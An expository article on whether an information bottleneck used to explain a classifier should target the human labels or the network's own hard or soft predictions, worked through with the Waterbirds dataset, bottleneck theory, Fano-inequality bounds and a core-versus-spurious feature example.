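# Human labels or the model's own predictions as the target of an information bottleneck

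## The information bottleneck and its two candidate targets

The information bottleneck is a method from information theory for compressing a signal while keeping the information it carries about a second variable, called the relevance variable or target. The choice of target determines which details of the signal survive. Some machine-learning researchers build a bottleneck into the training of a neural network so that the network discards useless detail. Others apply one to a trained network to find out which parts of an input, or of the network's internal activity, matter for its output. In this second use, the target can be either the label that people attached to each input or the prediction that the network itself produces.

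A bird classifier shows how a model's predictions can differ from the human labels. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by combining bird photographs from one collection with landscapes from another. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training pictures appear against an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear against a forest. A network can therefore get most of the training set right from the background alone. In the test pictures, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

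Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way and got 97.3% average accuracy on test pictures, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) got 93.6% average and 74.9% worst-group accuracy from ordinary training. The two averages are not comparable because Sagawa and colleagues weighted the four groups by their share of the training data, where matching backgrounds dominate, while Roder and Schweighofer used plain accuracy over the test set. Roder and Schweighofer then trained without the 240 mismatched pictures out of 4,795, which were the only training pictures for which going by the background gave the wrong answer. Overall accuracy fell to 68.4% and worst-group accuracy to 33.4%.

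For example, such a network classifies a mallard pasted onto a forest as a landbird. The label is "waterbird", so a bottleneck with a label target has to keep whatever in the network's activity indicates a waterbird, perhaps the bill or the outline. A bottleneck with a prediction target instead has to keep whatever is associated with the output "landbird", very likely the forest. Explaining why the network got the mallard wrong therefore seems to require the prediction target. Whether that target isolates what the network relies on is harder to answer and requires some definitions first.

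### Entropy, mutual information and the data processing inequality

Entropy measures how uncertain the value of a variable is. For a variable Y with probabilities p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

in bits. Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, glosses it as roughly the smallest number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine the exact value. In the Waterbirds training set 1,113 of the 4,795 pictures show waterbirds, which gives the label an entropy of 0.78 bits; an even split would give exactly 1.

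Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable saves, on average, in describing another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the entropy of Y that remains once X is known. It is symmetric in the two variables, never negative, and zero only when they are independent. Roder and Schweighofer give the training counts for each group: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. From these one can work out that knowing the background lowers the entropy of the label from 0.78 bits to 0.24, so the background carries 0.54 bits about the label. In the test set, with its even split, the same calculation gives zero. Mutual information belongs to a pair of variables under a particular distribution of inputs, and a different collection of pictures can change it without any change to the network.

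The data processing inequality limits what later processing can do. If C depends on A only by way of B, the three form a Markov chain A – B – C, and

I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B).

If one layer of the bird network retained only the background, it would contain 0.54 bits of information about the label on the training distribution, and no later layer could contain more.

### The objective and the role of β

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) addressed a weakness in the theory of lossy compression. That theory needs a distortion function, which is a rule for how bad each possible loss of detail is. The right rule is usually unknown, and choosing an arbitrary one amounts to selecting features arbitrarily. The paper instead let a second variable define what is relevant. For a speech recording, that variable could be the transcript if the aim is speech recognition, or the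 speaker's identity if the aim is to recognise voices, and different parts of the recording would count as relevant in each case. Choosing between human labels and the model's own predictions is a later case of choosing this second variable.

With X for the input and Z for the compressed variable, the objective is to

maximise I(Z; target) − β I(X;Z).

The first term rewards information about the target, and the second penalizes information about the input. The weight β, which is zero or positive, sets the size of the penalty, so another bit about the input is worth keeping only if it adds at least β bits about the target. At β = 0 there is no penalty, and Z may simply copy X. At β = 1 or above, an empty Z does as well as any other, because Z cannot hold more information about the target than about the input.

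*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) uses this form. Tishby and colleagues attached β to the other term, so in their paper a large β means light compression. This reversal makes β easy to misread when comparing papers.

In practice the bottleneck can fail well before β reaches 1, probably in part because workable versions of the method overestimate I(X;Z) and so penalize it too heavily. Alemi and colleagues trained networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and saw the error rate rise sharply once β passed about 0.01. At that point Z held fewer than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits about the image, too few to distinguish ten digits. Their best results came at much lower β, where Z held an estimated 10 to 100 bits. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) put a bottleneck inside an already trained ResNet-50 to produce heatmaps of the important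 image regions. They saw a similar failure when β was too high, with the heatmap becoming uniform and the probability of the correct class dropping to zero.

*Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (Armano, 2025) cites a complaint by Wu and colleagues that researchers typically choose β by experiment, with little theory to guide them. Anyone comparing two targets must also account for β, because changing β alone can turn a detailed heatmap blank.

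### Where the label and the prediction stand

Let T be the network's internal representation at some layer, Y the label and Ŷ the prediction. The four variables form a chain:

Y – X – T – Ŷ.

The label precedes the network's processing, and the prediction results from it. Labels shape the network's weights during training, but *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) describes the trained network as receiving only X and processing it layer by layer into Ŷ. Relabelling the mallard picture after training would therefore not change T.

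Applied to the label, the data processing inequality gives

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;T) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ).

Tishby and Zaslavsky conclude that information about the label lost in one layer cannot reappear in a later one. The chain also allows T to contain more information about the label than the prediction does. For example, a middle layer may encode the mallard's outline even if the outline doesn't affect the answer. An objective that targets the label rewards keeping that outline.

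In an ordinary network, T is a fixed function of X, and Ŷ depends on X only through T, so I(T;Ŷ) = I(X;Ŷ). Every layer therefore carries all the information about the prediction that the input does. Unless the network gives the same output for every input, a bottleneck can extract information about the prediction at any depth, whereas information about the label may already have been lost in an earlier layer.

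A classifier normally outputs a probability for each class, so "the prediction" is ambiguous. The hard prediction is the class with the highest probability, while the soft prediction is the whole distribution or a sample drawn from it. If the network assigns "landbird" a probability of 0.51 for one picture and 0.99 for another, the hard predictions are identical, so a bottleneck with a hard target can merge the two pictures. A soft target rewards preserving the difference between the near-tie and the confident answer. *Learning to Explain* (2018), which selects the features of each input that are most informative about a model's response, uses the soft version and treats the model's output as a conditional distribution given the input.

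The maximum information T can carry about the prediction also differs between the two versions. T determines a hard prediction, so it carries all H(Ŷ) bits. A sampled prediction includes randomness that no representation can remove, nearly 1 bit for the picture at 0.51 and about 0.08 bits for the one at 0.99.

Labels are less objective than the usual name "ground truth" suggests, because someone had to decide which birds count as waterbirds. *Just Train Twice* counts seabirds (such as the albatross, gull and puffin) and waterfowl (such as the mallard and grebe) as waterbirds, and every other species as a landbird. This rule makes the belted kingfisher a landbird, although it lives on riverbanks and eats fish. The convention is perfectly usable, but a bottleneck with a label target measures how the network's activity relates to that convention.

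### Why labels came first

Tishby and Zaslavsky, who brought the bottleneck to neural networks, described the goal of learning from labels as capturing and efficiently representing the information in the input about the label. They proposed I(Y;Ŷ) as the natural measure of a network's quality. The label is the only sensible target for this kind of learning, because a network's predictions are worthless at the start of training, and a bottleneck that preserved them would preserve the errors that training is supposed to remove. Tishby and Zaslavsky also noted that each layer can be measured by its information about the predicted output, but their theory uses the label as the target. Alemi and colleagues, who turned the idea into a practical training method, state in a footnote that their Y is the ground-truth label and does not depend on the network's parameters.

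An explanation of a trained network has to describe the network as it is, including its mistakes. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that explain a model by withholding features from it, distinguishes the information that a set of features carries about the true response from the information it carries about the model's output. The second quantity is the relevant one for explaining the network, because the true response is a fact about the world the data came from and not about the model.

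Researchers have not settled on either target. Schulz and colleagues want to estimate the information a network uses for its prediction, yet they write the objective with the labels Y and describe the aim as keeping what is necessary for correct classification. Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, keep the formula but make Y the output of the model under study. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)*, use Bang and colleagues' method but return to the original labels. They argue that approximating the model's output is unnecessary because current models are so accurate, with over 99% on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 and over 90% on ImageNet, that learning the labels directly makes no significant difference.

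This is reasonable for their purpose, which was to extract useful features and retrain the model on them, but it is a weak argument about explanation. Accuracy is how often the label and the hard prediction agree, and the interesting cases are often those where they disagree. The movie-review classifier in Bang and colleagues' experiments was right on 87% of test reviews, so the two targets differ outright on the other 13%. The Waterbirds network averaged 97.3% accuracy but still got 40% of one group wrong.

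Liu and colleagues' results are also mixed. On CIFAR-10, with 16 image patches kept, the version trained to imitate the model classified more accurately at all three values of β they tried (65% to 69%, against 55% to 65% for the version trained on labels). With 64 patches kept, the version trained on labels was more accurate.

### Making the objective computable

Calculating I(Z;Y) exactly requires the true probability of each label given each value of Z, and for images or text nobody has it. Alemi and colleagues get round this with a decoder, a model q(y|z) that takes Z and outputs a guess at the target. The decoder's cross-entropy is its average penalty in bits,

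CE = −E[log₂ q(y|z)],

which is small when the decoder gives high probability to the right answer. This penalty is equal to H(Y|Z), the uncertainty that really remains, plus a term for how far the decoder's probabilities lie from the true ones. The extra term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. So CE is at least H(Y|Z), and substituting it into the definition of mutual information gives

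I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − CE.

If a decoder for the bird labels averages 0.30 bits of cross-entropy on the training distribution, Z must hold at least 0.78 − 0.30 = 0.48 bits about the label. H(Y) stays fixed as Z and the decoder change, so lowering the cross-entropy, which is the usual loss for classifiers, raises this bound. The other term in the objective, I(X;Z), can be bounded from above in a similar way, by replacing the true overall distribution of Z with a simple one such as a Gaussian. Together, the two bounds give a lower bound on the whole objective, which ordinary gradient-based training can raise.

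The derivation doesn't require Y to be a human label. If the network's prediction Ŷ replaces Y, the bound becomes I(Z;Ŷ) ≥ H(Ŷ) − CE, where CE is now the decoder's cross-entropy against that prediction. For a soft prediction, the penalty on each input becomes −Σ p(c|x) log₂ q(c|z), summed over the classes c, where p(c|x) is the network's output probability. Bang and colleagues use the same bound as Alemi and colleagues, with the model's output as Y. Switching targets can take a single line of code.

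The label and the prediction generally have different entropies, so their raw cross-entropies are not comparable. If a network predicts "landbird" 90% of the time, the entropy of its hard prediction is only 0.47 bits. A decoder with the same cross-entropy of 0.30 bits would then guarantee 0.17 bits of information about the prediction, compared with 0.48 bits about the label.

The bound is also one-sided, so a high cross-entropy may mean either that Z lacks the information or that the decoder is too weak to extract it. Alemi and colleagues train a new decoder, as do Bang and colleagues, whereas Schulz and colleagues use the network's own later layers as the decoder. A new decoder can pick up information that the original network never uses, so the choice of decoder can affect the result even for a fixed target.

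## What the best possible bottleneck keeps under each target

Real bottlenecks fall short of the ideal because decoders are imperfect and training can stall. If the decoder were perfect and Z could be any function of the input, random or not, the best Z would depend only on the target and the distribution of inputs. Statisticians call this ideal Z a minimal sufficient statistic.

### Minimal sufficient statistics

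A statistic S is any quantity computed from the input X. It is sufficient for a target Y if it carries all the information X has about Y, that is, if I(S;Y) = I(X;Y). The whole input is trivially sufficient, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), so the useful notion is the minimal sufficient statistic, which is a function of every other sufficient statistic. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) describes it as the coarsest partition of the inputs that loses no information about the target.

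For a classification target, the minimal sufficient statistic is the posterior, the list of probabilities p(y|x) for all classes y. It is sufficient because two inputs with the same posterior give the same evidence about the target. It is minimal because any sufficient statistic S satisfies p(y|x) = p(y|S(x)), so S determines the posterior.

When β is very small, the bottleneck objective amounts to keeping all the information about the target at the lowest cost in I(X;Z), and the minimal sufficient statistic does exactly that. A larger β gives a coarser or noisier version of it. This follows from a condition that every optimal bottleneck satisfies, which Goldfeld and Polyanskiy reproduce from the original 1999 paper. With β attached to the compression term, as in the objective above, the condition is

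p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)] / β),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats (units of 1.44 bits). The input x enters only through its posterior, so the bottleneck treats inputs with equal posteriors alike at every β.

Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, proves this in general and calculates how much unnecessary information other encoders keep. If an encoder distinguishes between inputs with equal posteriors, averaging it over those inputs leaves the information about the target unchanged and lowers I(X;Z) by exactly I(X;Z|S), where S is the posterior. In Armstrong's example, the input consists of one relevant bit and d random bits unrelated to the target. Copying the random bits adds d bits to I(X;Z) but no information about the target.

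*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) states that for continuous inputs, the formal link between the bottleneck and minimal sufficient statistics holds in only one direction. This matters little here because Armstrong's theorem covers continuous inputs, and digital images have discrete pixel values.

The posterior is a different object for each of the three targets:

- **Label.** The minimal sufficient statistic is the true posterior: among all pictures like this one, the share that show a waterbird. This is a fact about the data, so an untrained network and a perfect one get the same answer. If every picture has exactly one possible label, the posterior is always 0 or 1 and the statistic is just the label.
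- **Soft prediction.** Here p(ŷ|x) is by definition the network's output distribution, so the statistic is the list of class probabilities that the network outputs.
- **Hard prediction.** All the probability sits on one class, so the statistic is the predicted class.

The predicted class alone is not generally sufficient for a soft target. Armstrong notes that a hard label is sufficient only if every input with that label has the same full posterior. The two pictures classified as "landbird" with probabilities 0.51 and 0.99 don't meet this condition.

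### Why a useful bottleneck must be restricted

None of these statistics describes the network's internal computation. When the network classifies a mallard on a forest background as a landbird, the ideal bottleneck for the hard prediction keeps only the symbol "landbird" and nothing about the forest. An unrestricted encoder can contain a complete copy of the network, run it, and keep only the answer. Two networks that produce the same outputs through different internal computations therefore have the same optimal bottleneck. With a label target, the encoder can contain a perfect bird classifier that has nothing in common with the network under study.

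Compressing the internal representation T instead of X helps less than one might expect. Since T determines the output distribution, the ideal bottleneck for the prediction is the same at every layer. For the label it becomes p(y|t), which could in principle show what information a layer has lost. But Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that an ordinary deterministic network often loses none. With strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh, a layer can encode an entire dataset in arbitrarily fine variations of T, and similar problems arise with ReLU. If every input produces a distinct value of T, then p(y|t) = p(y|x), and the ideal bottleneck again depends only on the data. One remedy they discuss is to add Gaussian noise to the output of every neuron, which masks the finest variations and makes the mutual information depend on the network's weights.

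An explanation method needs a similar restriction. For instance, it can allow Z to contain only noisy copies of the network's existing components and let the optimisation choose how much noise to add to each one. Z then can't contain a newly computed summary, so it can preserve "landbird" only if some components stay readable, and those components are the explanation.

Suppose a layer has one component for the background and another for the bird's outline, and the network answers from the background. In the Waterbirds test pictures, where the background carries no information about the label, a restricted bottleneck leaves the background component readable if the target is the prediction, and the outline component readable if the target is the label. An unrestricted bottleneck would hold only "landbird" or "waterbird" under either target, and would not show where the answer came from.

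### When the input determines the target

Even in theory, the ideal bottleneck behaves oddly for many classification targets. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) studies targets that are a deterministic function of the input, Y = f(X). It uses the bottleneck curve, which plots the largest achievable I(Z;Y) against the number of bits r that Z may hold about the input.

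No bottleneck can hold more than r bits about the target, or more than H(Y). For a deterministic target the curve reaches both limits:

largest I(Z;Y) = min{r, H(Y)}.

The curve rises with slope 1 until it reaches H(Y), then stays flat. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (2026) lists this as one of the few cases in which the exact curve is known.

A simple bottleneck reaches every point on the rising part. With probability α it outputs the correct answer f(X), and otherwise it outputs an erasure symbol that carries no information. With ten equally common classes, H(Y) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. At α = 0.5, the output Z reveals the class half the time and leaves all 3.32 bits of uncertainty the other half. On average 1.66 bits of uncertainty remain, so Z carries 1.66 bits about the target. It also carries 1.66 bits about the input, because it depends on the input only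 through the class. This point lies on the curve, so no bottleneck that keeps 1.66 bits about the input can carry more information about the target.

The straight line is a problem for anyone who hopes to explore the curve by varying β. For a deterministic target,

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − β) I(Z;Y) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y),

and a Z that simply copies the answer reaches this maximum for every β from 0 to 1. In the ten-class case with β = 0.1, the copy scores 2.99, the half-erased version scores 1.49, and a Z that holds the class plus enough other detail to make 8 bits scores 2.52. At β = 0.9 the copy still beats the half-erased version, by 0.33 to 0.17. Only at β = 1 do they tie, and then every point on the rising line ties with them. Any β strictly between 0 and 1 therefore gives the same corner of the curve, where Z holds the class and nothing else. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that this is convenient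 for someone who wants precisely that corner, since the choice of β stops mattering.

Kolchinsky and colleagues show that the bottleneck objective does not favor merging similar classes, such as border collies and golden retrievers, over merging dissimilar ones, such as border collies and teapots. For any meaningful compression on the curve, there is an erasure bottleneck that has the same two information values but compresses by discarding the input at random. The deterministic information bottleneck, a variant that replaces I(X;Z) with the entropy of Z, removes the random erasures. But its objective still gives the same score to grouping border collies with teapots as to grouping them with golden retrievers, provided the classes are equally common.

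Neither target distinguishes much between a network's layers on a training set that the network has nearly memorised. All layers carry the same information about the hard prediction, and Kolchinsky and colleagues show that this also holds for labels if the network makes no errors. They use Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain the label can be when guesses at it are usually right. By that inequality, the last layer of a ten-class network with a 1% error rate lacks at most 0.11 of the label's 3.32 bits, so the layers can differ by no more than that in their information about the label.

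### The MNIST demonstration and the squared penalty

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST with a network whose bottleneck was a layer of two units with Gaussian noise added. They trained it 20 times for each value of β and kept the run with the best objective. The ordinary objective produced only three kinds of solution. With β = 0, Z held about 8 nats (11.5 bits) of information about the image, much of it irrelevant to the digit. With any small positive β, the images formed ten compact clusters, one for each digit, which corresponds to the corner of the curve. At β ≈ 0.45, all the images collapsed into one cluster and Z held no information about them. In theory this collapse should happen at β = 1, and Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute the gap to practical details of the optimisation.

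Their repair is to square the compression term:

maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)².

On the rising part of the curve, where both quantities equal r, the objective is r − βr², which is largest at r = 1/(2β). Each compression level below the corner now has its own β. For ten balanced classes, β ≈ 0.30 selects the point at 1.66 bits, and any β below about 0.15 selects the corner. These β values assume information is measured in bits, because the squared penalty makes β depend on the unit.

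On MNIST the squared version worked as intended, with the number of clusters falling gradually from 10 to 6, 3 and 1 as β rose from 0.05 to 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0. But the clusters were not meaningful. One three-cluster solution put the digit 1 in one cluster, the digit 7 in another, and the remaining eight digits in the third. Other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently. This happened even though the encoder could only compute a deterministic function of the image and add Gaussian noise, which ruled out random erasure, one kind of trivial solution.

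Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019) generalised the repair in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, proving that any penalty u(I(X;Z)) works if u is increasing and strictly convex. They also gave a formula for the β that selects a chosen compression level when the shape of the curve is known. On MNIST, they reached a chosen level of 2 bits with an exponential penalty so steep that many values of β led to nearly the same level. In their other experiments, information about the target still jumped as β changed. The jumps matched changes in the number of clusters, a connection they could not prove.

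### Hard and soft predictions

A network with fixed weights and no randomness gives each input one top class, so its hard prediction is a deterministic target. Labels are deterministic if each input has a single label. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that most training sets meet this condition because no input occurs twice, even when the labelling is uncertain in reality. Datasets that record disagreement among annotators are an exception. Choosing between labels and hard predictions therefore does not avoid the straight-line curve or the erasure solutions.

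Soft predictions can avoid these problems. Kolchinsky and colleagues cite a result that the curve is strictly concave, with no straight stretches, if every class has a positive probability for every input. The usual softmax output layer, which exponentiates the network's scores and rescales them to add up to 1, always meets this condition. The result applies only if we treat the prediction as a sample from the output distribution, as the soft cross-entropy does. The list of probabilities is a deterministic function of the input, so a bottleneck that had to preserve the exact list would have the same problems.

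Suppose that four equally common kinds of picture receive landbird probabilities of 0.99, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.01. For the hard prediction, the best Z sorts them into two groups by predicted class for any β between 0 and 1. For the soft prediction, this sorting keeps 1 bit about the picture but only 0.19 of the 0.46 bits available about the target. Sorting into three groups, with the two near-ties together, keeps 1.5 bits about the picture and almost all of the 0.46 bits about the target. At β = 0.1, it scores better than any other grouping. Separating the near-ties as well would keep another half a bit about the picture but add only about 0.0001 bits about the target, so it improves the score only at extremely small β. With the soft target, the best Z at β = 0.1 therefore merges two kinds of picture with different predicted classes and separates kinds with the same predicted class, and β affects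 how much detail Z keeps.

The benefit shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Kolchinsky and colleagues bound how far the best solution can be from the corner when the target is nearly deterministic. Let ε be twice the average probability that the network assigns outside its top class, with ε at most 0.5, and let |Y| be the number of classes. Define

γ = −3ε log ε + 5ε log |Y|.

For any β between 0 and 1, the optimal Z satisfies

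−γ/(1 − β) ≤ I(X;Z) − H(Y) ≤ γ/β,

and I(Z;Y) lies at most γ/(1 − β) below H(Y). Erasure solutions also remain within γ of the best possible at every compression level.

| Average probability outside the top class | γ for ten classes | Largest distance from the corner at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 bits | 0.17 bits |
| 1% | 0.67 bits | 1.34 bits |
| 3% | 1.73 bits | 3.45 bits |

If a ten-class network puts only 0.1% of its probability outside the top class on average, a soft target behaves almost like a hard one. At 3%, the bound exceeds the full 3.32 bits, so it no longer rules out an empty Z. The problem may still remain, since the bound may be loose. The bound also concerns an average over inputs, and a network can be almost certain about most pictures but undecided about a few. Kolchinsky and colleagues stress that the output distributions on rare inputs can be arbitrarily far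 from deterministic.

### Raising the output temperature

An obvious way to make a confident network's outputs less deterministic is to raise the temperature τ, a number that divides the scores s before the softmax:

p(k|x) = exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ).

The technique comes from knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that it is used because trained networks tend to produce sharply peaked distributions, which may be less informative for the student. In an example from *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015), a temperature of 3 turns the probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 into 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. This raises the entropy from 0.32 to 1.29 bits and the probability outside the top class from 5% to 36%. A bottleneck with the softened output as its target would be much further from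 the deterministic case.

Using one temperature τ for all inputs leaves the minimal sufficient statistic essentially unchanged, because raising each softened probability to the power τ and rescaling recovers the original distribution. A lossless bottleneck would therefore group the inputs exactly as before. In a lossy bottleneck, however, the temperature changes how much each distinction counts toward the objective. In the example, the second class goes from about 4% as likely as the top class to about a third as likely, so differences between unlikely classes matter far more to the objective than to the network's actual output. The resulting explanation describes a less confident network than the real one.

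Softening also reduces the total information available about the target. At a temperature of 3, the four landbird probabilities from the earlier example become roughly 0.82, 0.503, 0.497 and 0.18, and this information falls from 0.46 to 0.16 bits. The same β then penalises detail more heavily relative to the information available, so comparing explanations across temperatures requires choosing β again for each temperature.

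A single temperature also doesn't suit every input. *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* (2026) found that a fixed temperature gives soft labels of very uneven entropy, some with little information about how the classes relate and others close to random noise. Setting the temperature separately for each input could even this out, but it would make the bottleneck less faithful as an explanation, because pictures with outputs of 0.99 and 0.80 could end up with the same softened distribution. The bottleneck would then not need to distinguish them, even though the network's own outputs differ.

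## How far the two answers can differ

For any bottleneck variable Z, a researcher can measure its information about the label, I(Z;Y), and about the prediction, I(Z;Ŷ). Here "prediction" means the hard prediction unless stated otherwise. The two values can differ only if the network's predictions sometimes differ from the labels, so the error rate limits the gap, and the limit is small for an accurate network. But the limit applies to an average over inputs, and a feature that decides the output only on rare inputs adds very little to that average.

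### An identity for the gap

Conditional mutual information is the number of bits that one variable adds about another for someone who already knows a third:

I(Z;Ŷ|Y) = H(Ŷ|Y) − H(Ŷ|Y,Z).

The chain rule for mutual information splits Z's information about the pair (Y, Ŷ) into two steps, which can come in either order:

I(Z;Y,Ŷ) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;Ŷ|Y)

I(Z;Y,Ŷ) = I(Z;Ŷ) + I(Z;Y|Ŷ).

The left-hand sides are the same, so the right-hand sides must be equal, and rearranging gives

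I(Z;Y) − I(Z;Ŷ) = I(Z;Y|Ŷ) − I(Z;Ŷ|Y).

The term I(Z;Y|Ŷ) is Z's information about the label beyond what the prediction provides. For example, among pictures the bird network classifies as landbirds, the outline of the bird helps pick out the misclassified mallards. The term I(Z;Ŷ|Y) is Z's information about how the network's prediction departs from the label. Among pictures of waterbirds, the background helps predict which ones the network will classify as landbirds. The identity holds for any three variables, so Z can be a whole bottleneck, a single neuron or a property of the picture.

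In research on fairness, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) prove the same identity in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, with a sensitive attribute such as gender in place of Z. They study whether a model's predictions depend on gender more than the labels do, and they call the difference "introduced mutual information". They call I(Z;Ŷ|Y) the separation gap, which is zero when gender gives no information about the prediction among people with the same true outcome. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) also derives the identity, for a variable that records which environment the data came from.

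A gap of zero does not mean that the conditional terms are zero, because they can cancel. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, show what cancels. They divide Z's information about Y and Ŷ into four parts, none of them negative. One part is unique to the label and another is unique to the prediction. A redundant part is available from either variable, and a synergistic part appears only when both are known. Each conditional term is a unique part plus the same synergistic part, so subtracting one from the other leaves

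I(Z;Y) − I(Z;Ŷ) = Uni(Z:Y|Ŷ) − Uni(Z:Ŷ|Y),

where Uni(Z:Y|Ŷ) is the part unique to the label and Uni(Z:Ŷ|Y) the part unique to the prediction.

In one of Hamman and Dutta's examples, a hiring model approves the qualified candidates from one group and the unqualified candidates from the other. Group membership is independent of qualification, and the groups are the same size. If half the candidates are qualified, group membership (Z) carries 0 bits about either the label (Y) or the prediction (Ŷ). But once qualification is known, group membership determines the decision, so I(Z;Ŷ|Y) is 1 bit. A method that ranks features one at a time would put group membership last under either target. A bottleneck that can keep several features together does better with a prediction target, because qualification and group membership jointly determine the decision. With a label target, keeping group membership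 adds nothing, since qualification alone gives the label.

### What the error rate guarantees

Conditional mutual information is never negative, and Z cannot remove more uncertainty than there is. I(Z;Y|Ŷ) therefore lies between 0 and H(Y|Ŷ), and I(Z;Ŷ|Y) lies between 0 and H(Ŷ|Y). Substituting these limits into the identity gives

−H(Ŷ|Y) ≤ I(Z;Y) − I(Z;Ŷ) ≤ H(Y|Ŷ).

The absolute gap is at most the larger of the two conditional entropies. No general bound can be tighter, because Z = Y reaches the upper limit and Z = Ŷ reaches the lower one.

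Fano's inequality turns this into a statement about accuracy. For a network with K classes and error rate ε,

H(Y|Ŷ) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1),

where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. Someone who knows the prediction and wants the label needs at most h(ε) bits on average to learn whether the network erred. If it did, another log₂(K − 1) bits at most identify the right class among the others. Swapping the roles of Y and Ŷ leaves the error rate unchanged, so H(Ŷ|Y) has the same bound.

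With 10 classes and 1% error, the bound is 0.11 bits out of 3.32, the same bound that limited the differences between layers. With 1,000 classes and 10% error, it is about 1.47 bits out of 9.97. These settings roughly match the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet accuracies that Liu and colleagues cited when they argued that the choice of target makes no significant difference. The bound supports their argument fairly well on CIFAR-10, at least for average information. On ImageNet, it allows a feature to carry well over one bit more information about one target than about the other.

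A looser form of Fano's inequality, which *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives as the standard one, replaces h(ε) with its maximum of 1 bit and K − 1 with K. For the ten-class network, this raises the bound from 0.11 bits to 1.03, so the sharper form is more useful for accurate networks.

Even the sharper form often overstates the uncertainty. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) show that, when all classes are equally common, the inequality is exact only if the error rate is the same for every predicted class and all the wrong classes are equally likely when the network errs. An image network's mistakes are unlikely to be this evenly spread, since it will confuse a border collie with another dog far more often than with a teapot. If the true class after an error were always one of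 four equally likely lookalikes, the 1,000-class figure would fall from 1.47 to 0.67 bits.

For a soft prediction, ε must be the error rate of a class sampled from the output distribution, which is the average probability the network gives to classes other than the label. Suppose a ten-class network ranks the right class first 99% of the time but gives it only 80% probability on average. Its samples are wrong 20% of the time, so ε rises from 0.01 to 0.2 and the bound rises from 0.11 to 1.36 bits. Some of that uncertainty is sampling noise that can't be predicted from any Z computed from the input, so the actual gap may be much smaller than the bound.

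### A core feature and a spurious feature

Let the label Y be a fair coin flip, so it has 1 bit of entropy. The core feature C always equals Y. The spurious feature S agrees with Y 90% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. The network outputs S, so its accuracy is 90%.

C carries 1 bit about the label and 1 − h(0.1) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the prediction. S carries 0.531 bits about the label and 1 bit about the prediction. C therefore ranks first when the target is the label, and S ranks first when it is the prediction. For each feature, the two values differ by 0.469 bits, which is exactly the Fano bound for two classes and 10% error.

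A bottleneck that can copy only C, S or both drops one feature entirely rather than just ranking it lower. With a label target, keeping C alone scores 1 − β. Adding S gives no more information about the label, but it increases the information kept about the input, which lowers the score by 0.469β. The best choice at any β between 0 and 1 is therefore to keep only C, even though the network uses only S. With a prediction target, the same calculation leads to keeping only S.

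This disagreement would not show up in the information values that the two bottlenecks reach. Both targets are fair coins and deterministic functions of the input, so they have the same bottleneck curve, and each bottleneck ends up with 1 bit about its own target. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that similar targets have similar curves. For the label and the hard prediction of a ten-class network with 1% error, their theorem limits the difference between the curves to about 0.49 bits at every compression level. The 0.11-bit bound above is tighter, and it applies to the curves because it holds for every Z, including the best one at each level. Neither result implies that the two targets have the same best Z.

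Changing how often S agrees with Y shows when the two targets can tell the features apart:

| Agreement of S with Y (also the accuracy) | Information about the other target, I(C;Ŷ) = I(S;Y) | Gap for each feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 0 |
| 99% | 0.919 bits | 0.081 bits |
| 90% | 0.531 bits | 0.469 bits |
| 50% | 0 | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.531 bits | 0.469 bits |
| 0% | 1 bit | 0 |

At 100% agreement, the two features are identical on every input, and so are the label and the prediction. No target can separate C from S on such data. Finding out which feature the network relies on would require changing one while holding the other fixed.

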